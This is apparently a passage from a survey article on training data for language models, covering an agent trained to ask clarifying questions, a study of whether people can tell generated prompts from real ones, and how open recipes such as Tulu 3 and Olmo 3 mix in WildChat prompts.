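The agent then trains with reinforcement learning and earns rewards for completing the task, following the user's preferences about communication and asking good questions. It gains 0.05 if the user can answer every question from the precise prompt. It loses 0.1 for each question the user can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work from the user, such as reading through the code.

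In a test of finding the functions that need changing, an agent that couldn't ask questions scored 64.5 with precise prompts and 44.1 with blurred ones. After the full training, an agent that could ask scored 56.3 with blurred prompts, so the questions recovered roughly three fifths of the loss. Training also raised the share of blurred tasks in which the agent asked something from 50% to 100%, and it still rarely asked when the prompt was precise. On full repair tasks with precise prompts, however, the success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

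Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with three agents on 100 tasks. The participants gave the trained agent an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. Training barely changed the share of problems the model solved (71%, up from 70%, compared with 85% for GPT-5), so the participants seem to have valued the questions themselves. They judged the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, though some complained of generic or excessive questions.

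This is the clearest evidence that vague prompts are useful for training, although the researchers made them vague on purpose. Unlike real vague prompts, these have a precise version that shows what the user wanted, so researchers can check the result. But the simulated user always knows the missing details, while a real user may not know which time zone the software uses, or that it matters. Penalizing questions that the user can't answer discourages the agent from asking them, but doesn't teach it to help the user find the answers.

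### Whether people can tell generated prompts from real ones

Generated prompts used to be easy to recognize, but this is changing. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared three kinds of prompt about political topics such as immigration and the war in Ukraine: real prompts from chat logs, templates with a topic inserted, and prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from detailed instructions and 20 real examples. Three people saw 120 sets with one prompt of each kind, and ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed.

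| Kind of prompt | Mean rank (1 is best) | Share of first places |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.25 | 39.2% |
| Generated | 1.26 | 36.1% |
| From a template | 1.53 | 24.7% |

Three annotators found the generated prompts as believable as the real ones. Because there were only three and they often disagreed, they could easily have missed small differences. They did notice the templates, though, so they weren't simply guessing.

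Chalkidis found that most real prompts don't separate neatly into a reusable template and a topic, because what the user thinks about the topic affects the whole sentence. FineInstructions fills in templates, so its prompts could also be unnatural, though probably less so than those in this test, because it has millions of templates, some with ten or more blanks.

In a second task, two people labeled each prompt as a request for writing help, information or the model's opinion. Their labels matched the intended ones much more closely for generated prompts (0.82, where 1 is full agreement) than for real ones (0.49). Some of the intended labels for real prompts may have been wrong, since a model assigned them first and a person then corrected them. But the gap, which did not appear in the ranking, also suggests that generated prompts have a clearer purpose, even when they look as human as real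 ones.

A prompt can look realistic on its own even when its dataset as a whole does not. For example, a real user could plausibly ask for a retirement toast and give the brother's name, his career and a funny story. But a thousand such requests, all with the details supplied, would be an unusual sample, because real users sometimes leave details out. To imitate a log of real prompts, a developer also has to match how often that happens.

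### What open training recipes do

Developers who publish their training data usually combine real and generated prompts:

| Recipe | Prompts from chat logs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (2024), instruction tuning | 100,000 from WildChat | about 11% of pairs |
| Re-Wild (2025), instruction tuning | about 247,000 from WildChat | about 67% of pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025), instruction tuning | about 84,000 pairs from WildChat | 3.7% of pairs, almost 9% of distinct prompts |
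| Olmo 3 Think (2025), preference training | 40,701 from WildChat | about 20% of prompts |
| FineInstructions (2026), pretraining | templates from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat | about 15% of pairs |

WildChat's share of the instruction-tuning pairs fell by about two thirds from Tulu 3 to Olmo 3, both developed by the Allen Institute for AI. Much of this drop is due to repeated prompts in Olmo 3's data. When each distinct prompt is counted once, the share fell only slightly.

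Of these recipes, only Tulu 3 has a well-known test of what the log contributes. When its developers left out the WildChat conversations, scores fell slightly on most benchmarks and most clearly on AlpacaEval, which resembles everyday chatbot use. We would expect this if the matching policy works. But leaving out the conversations removed GPT-4's responses as well as the users' prompts, so the drop doesn't show how much the prompts themselves helped.
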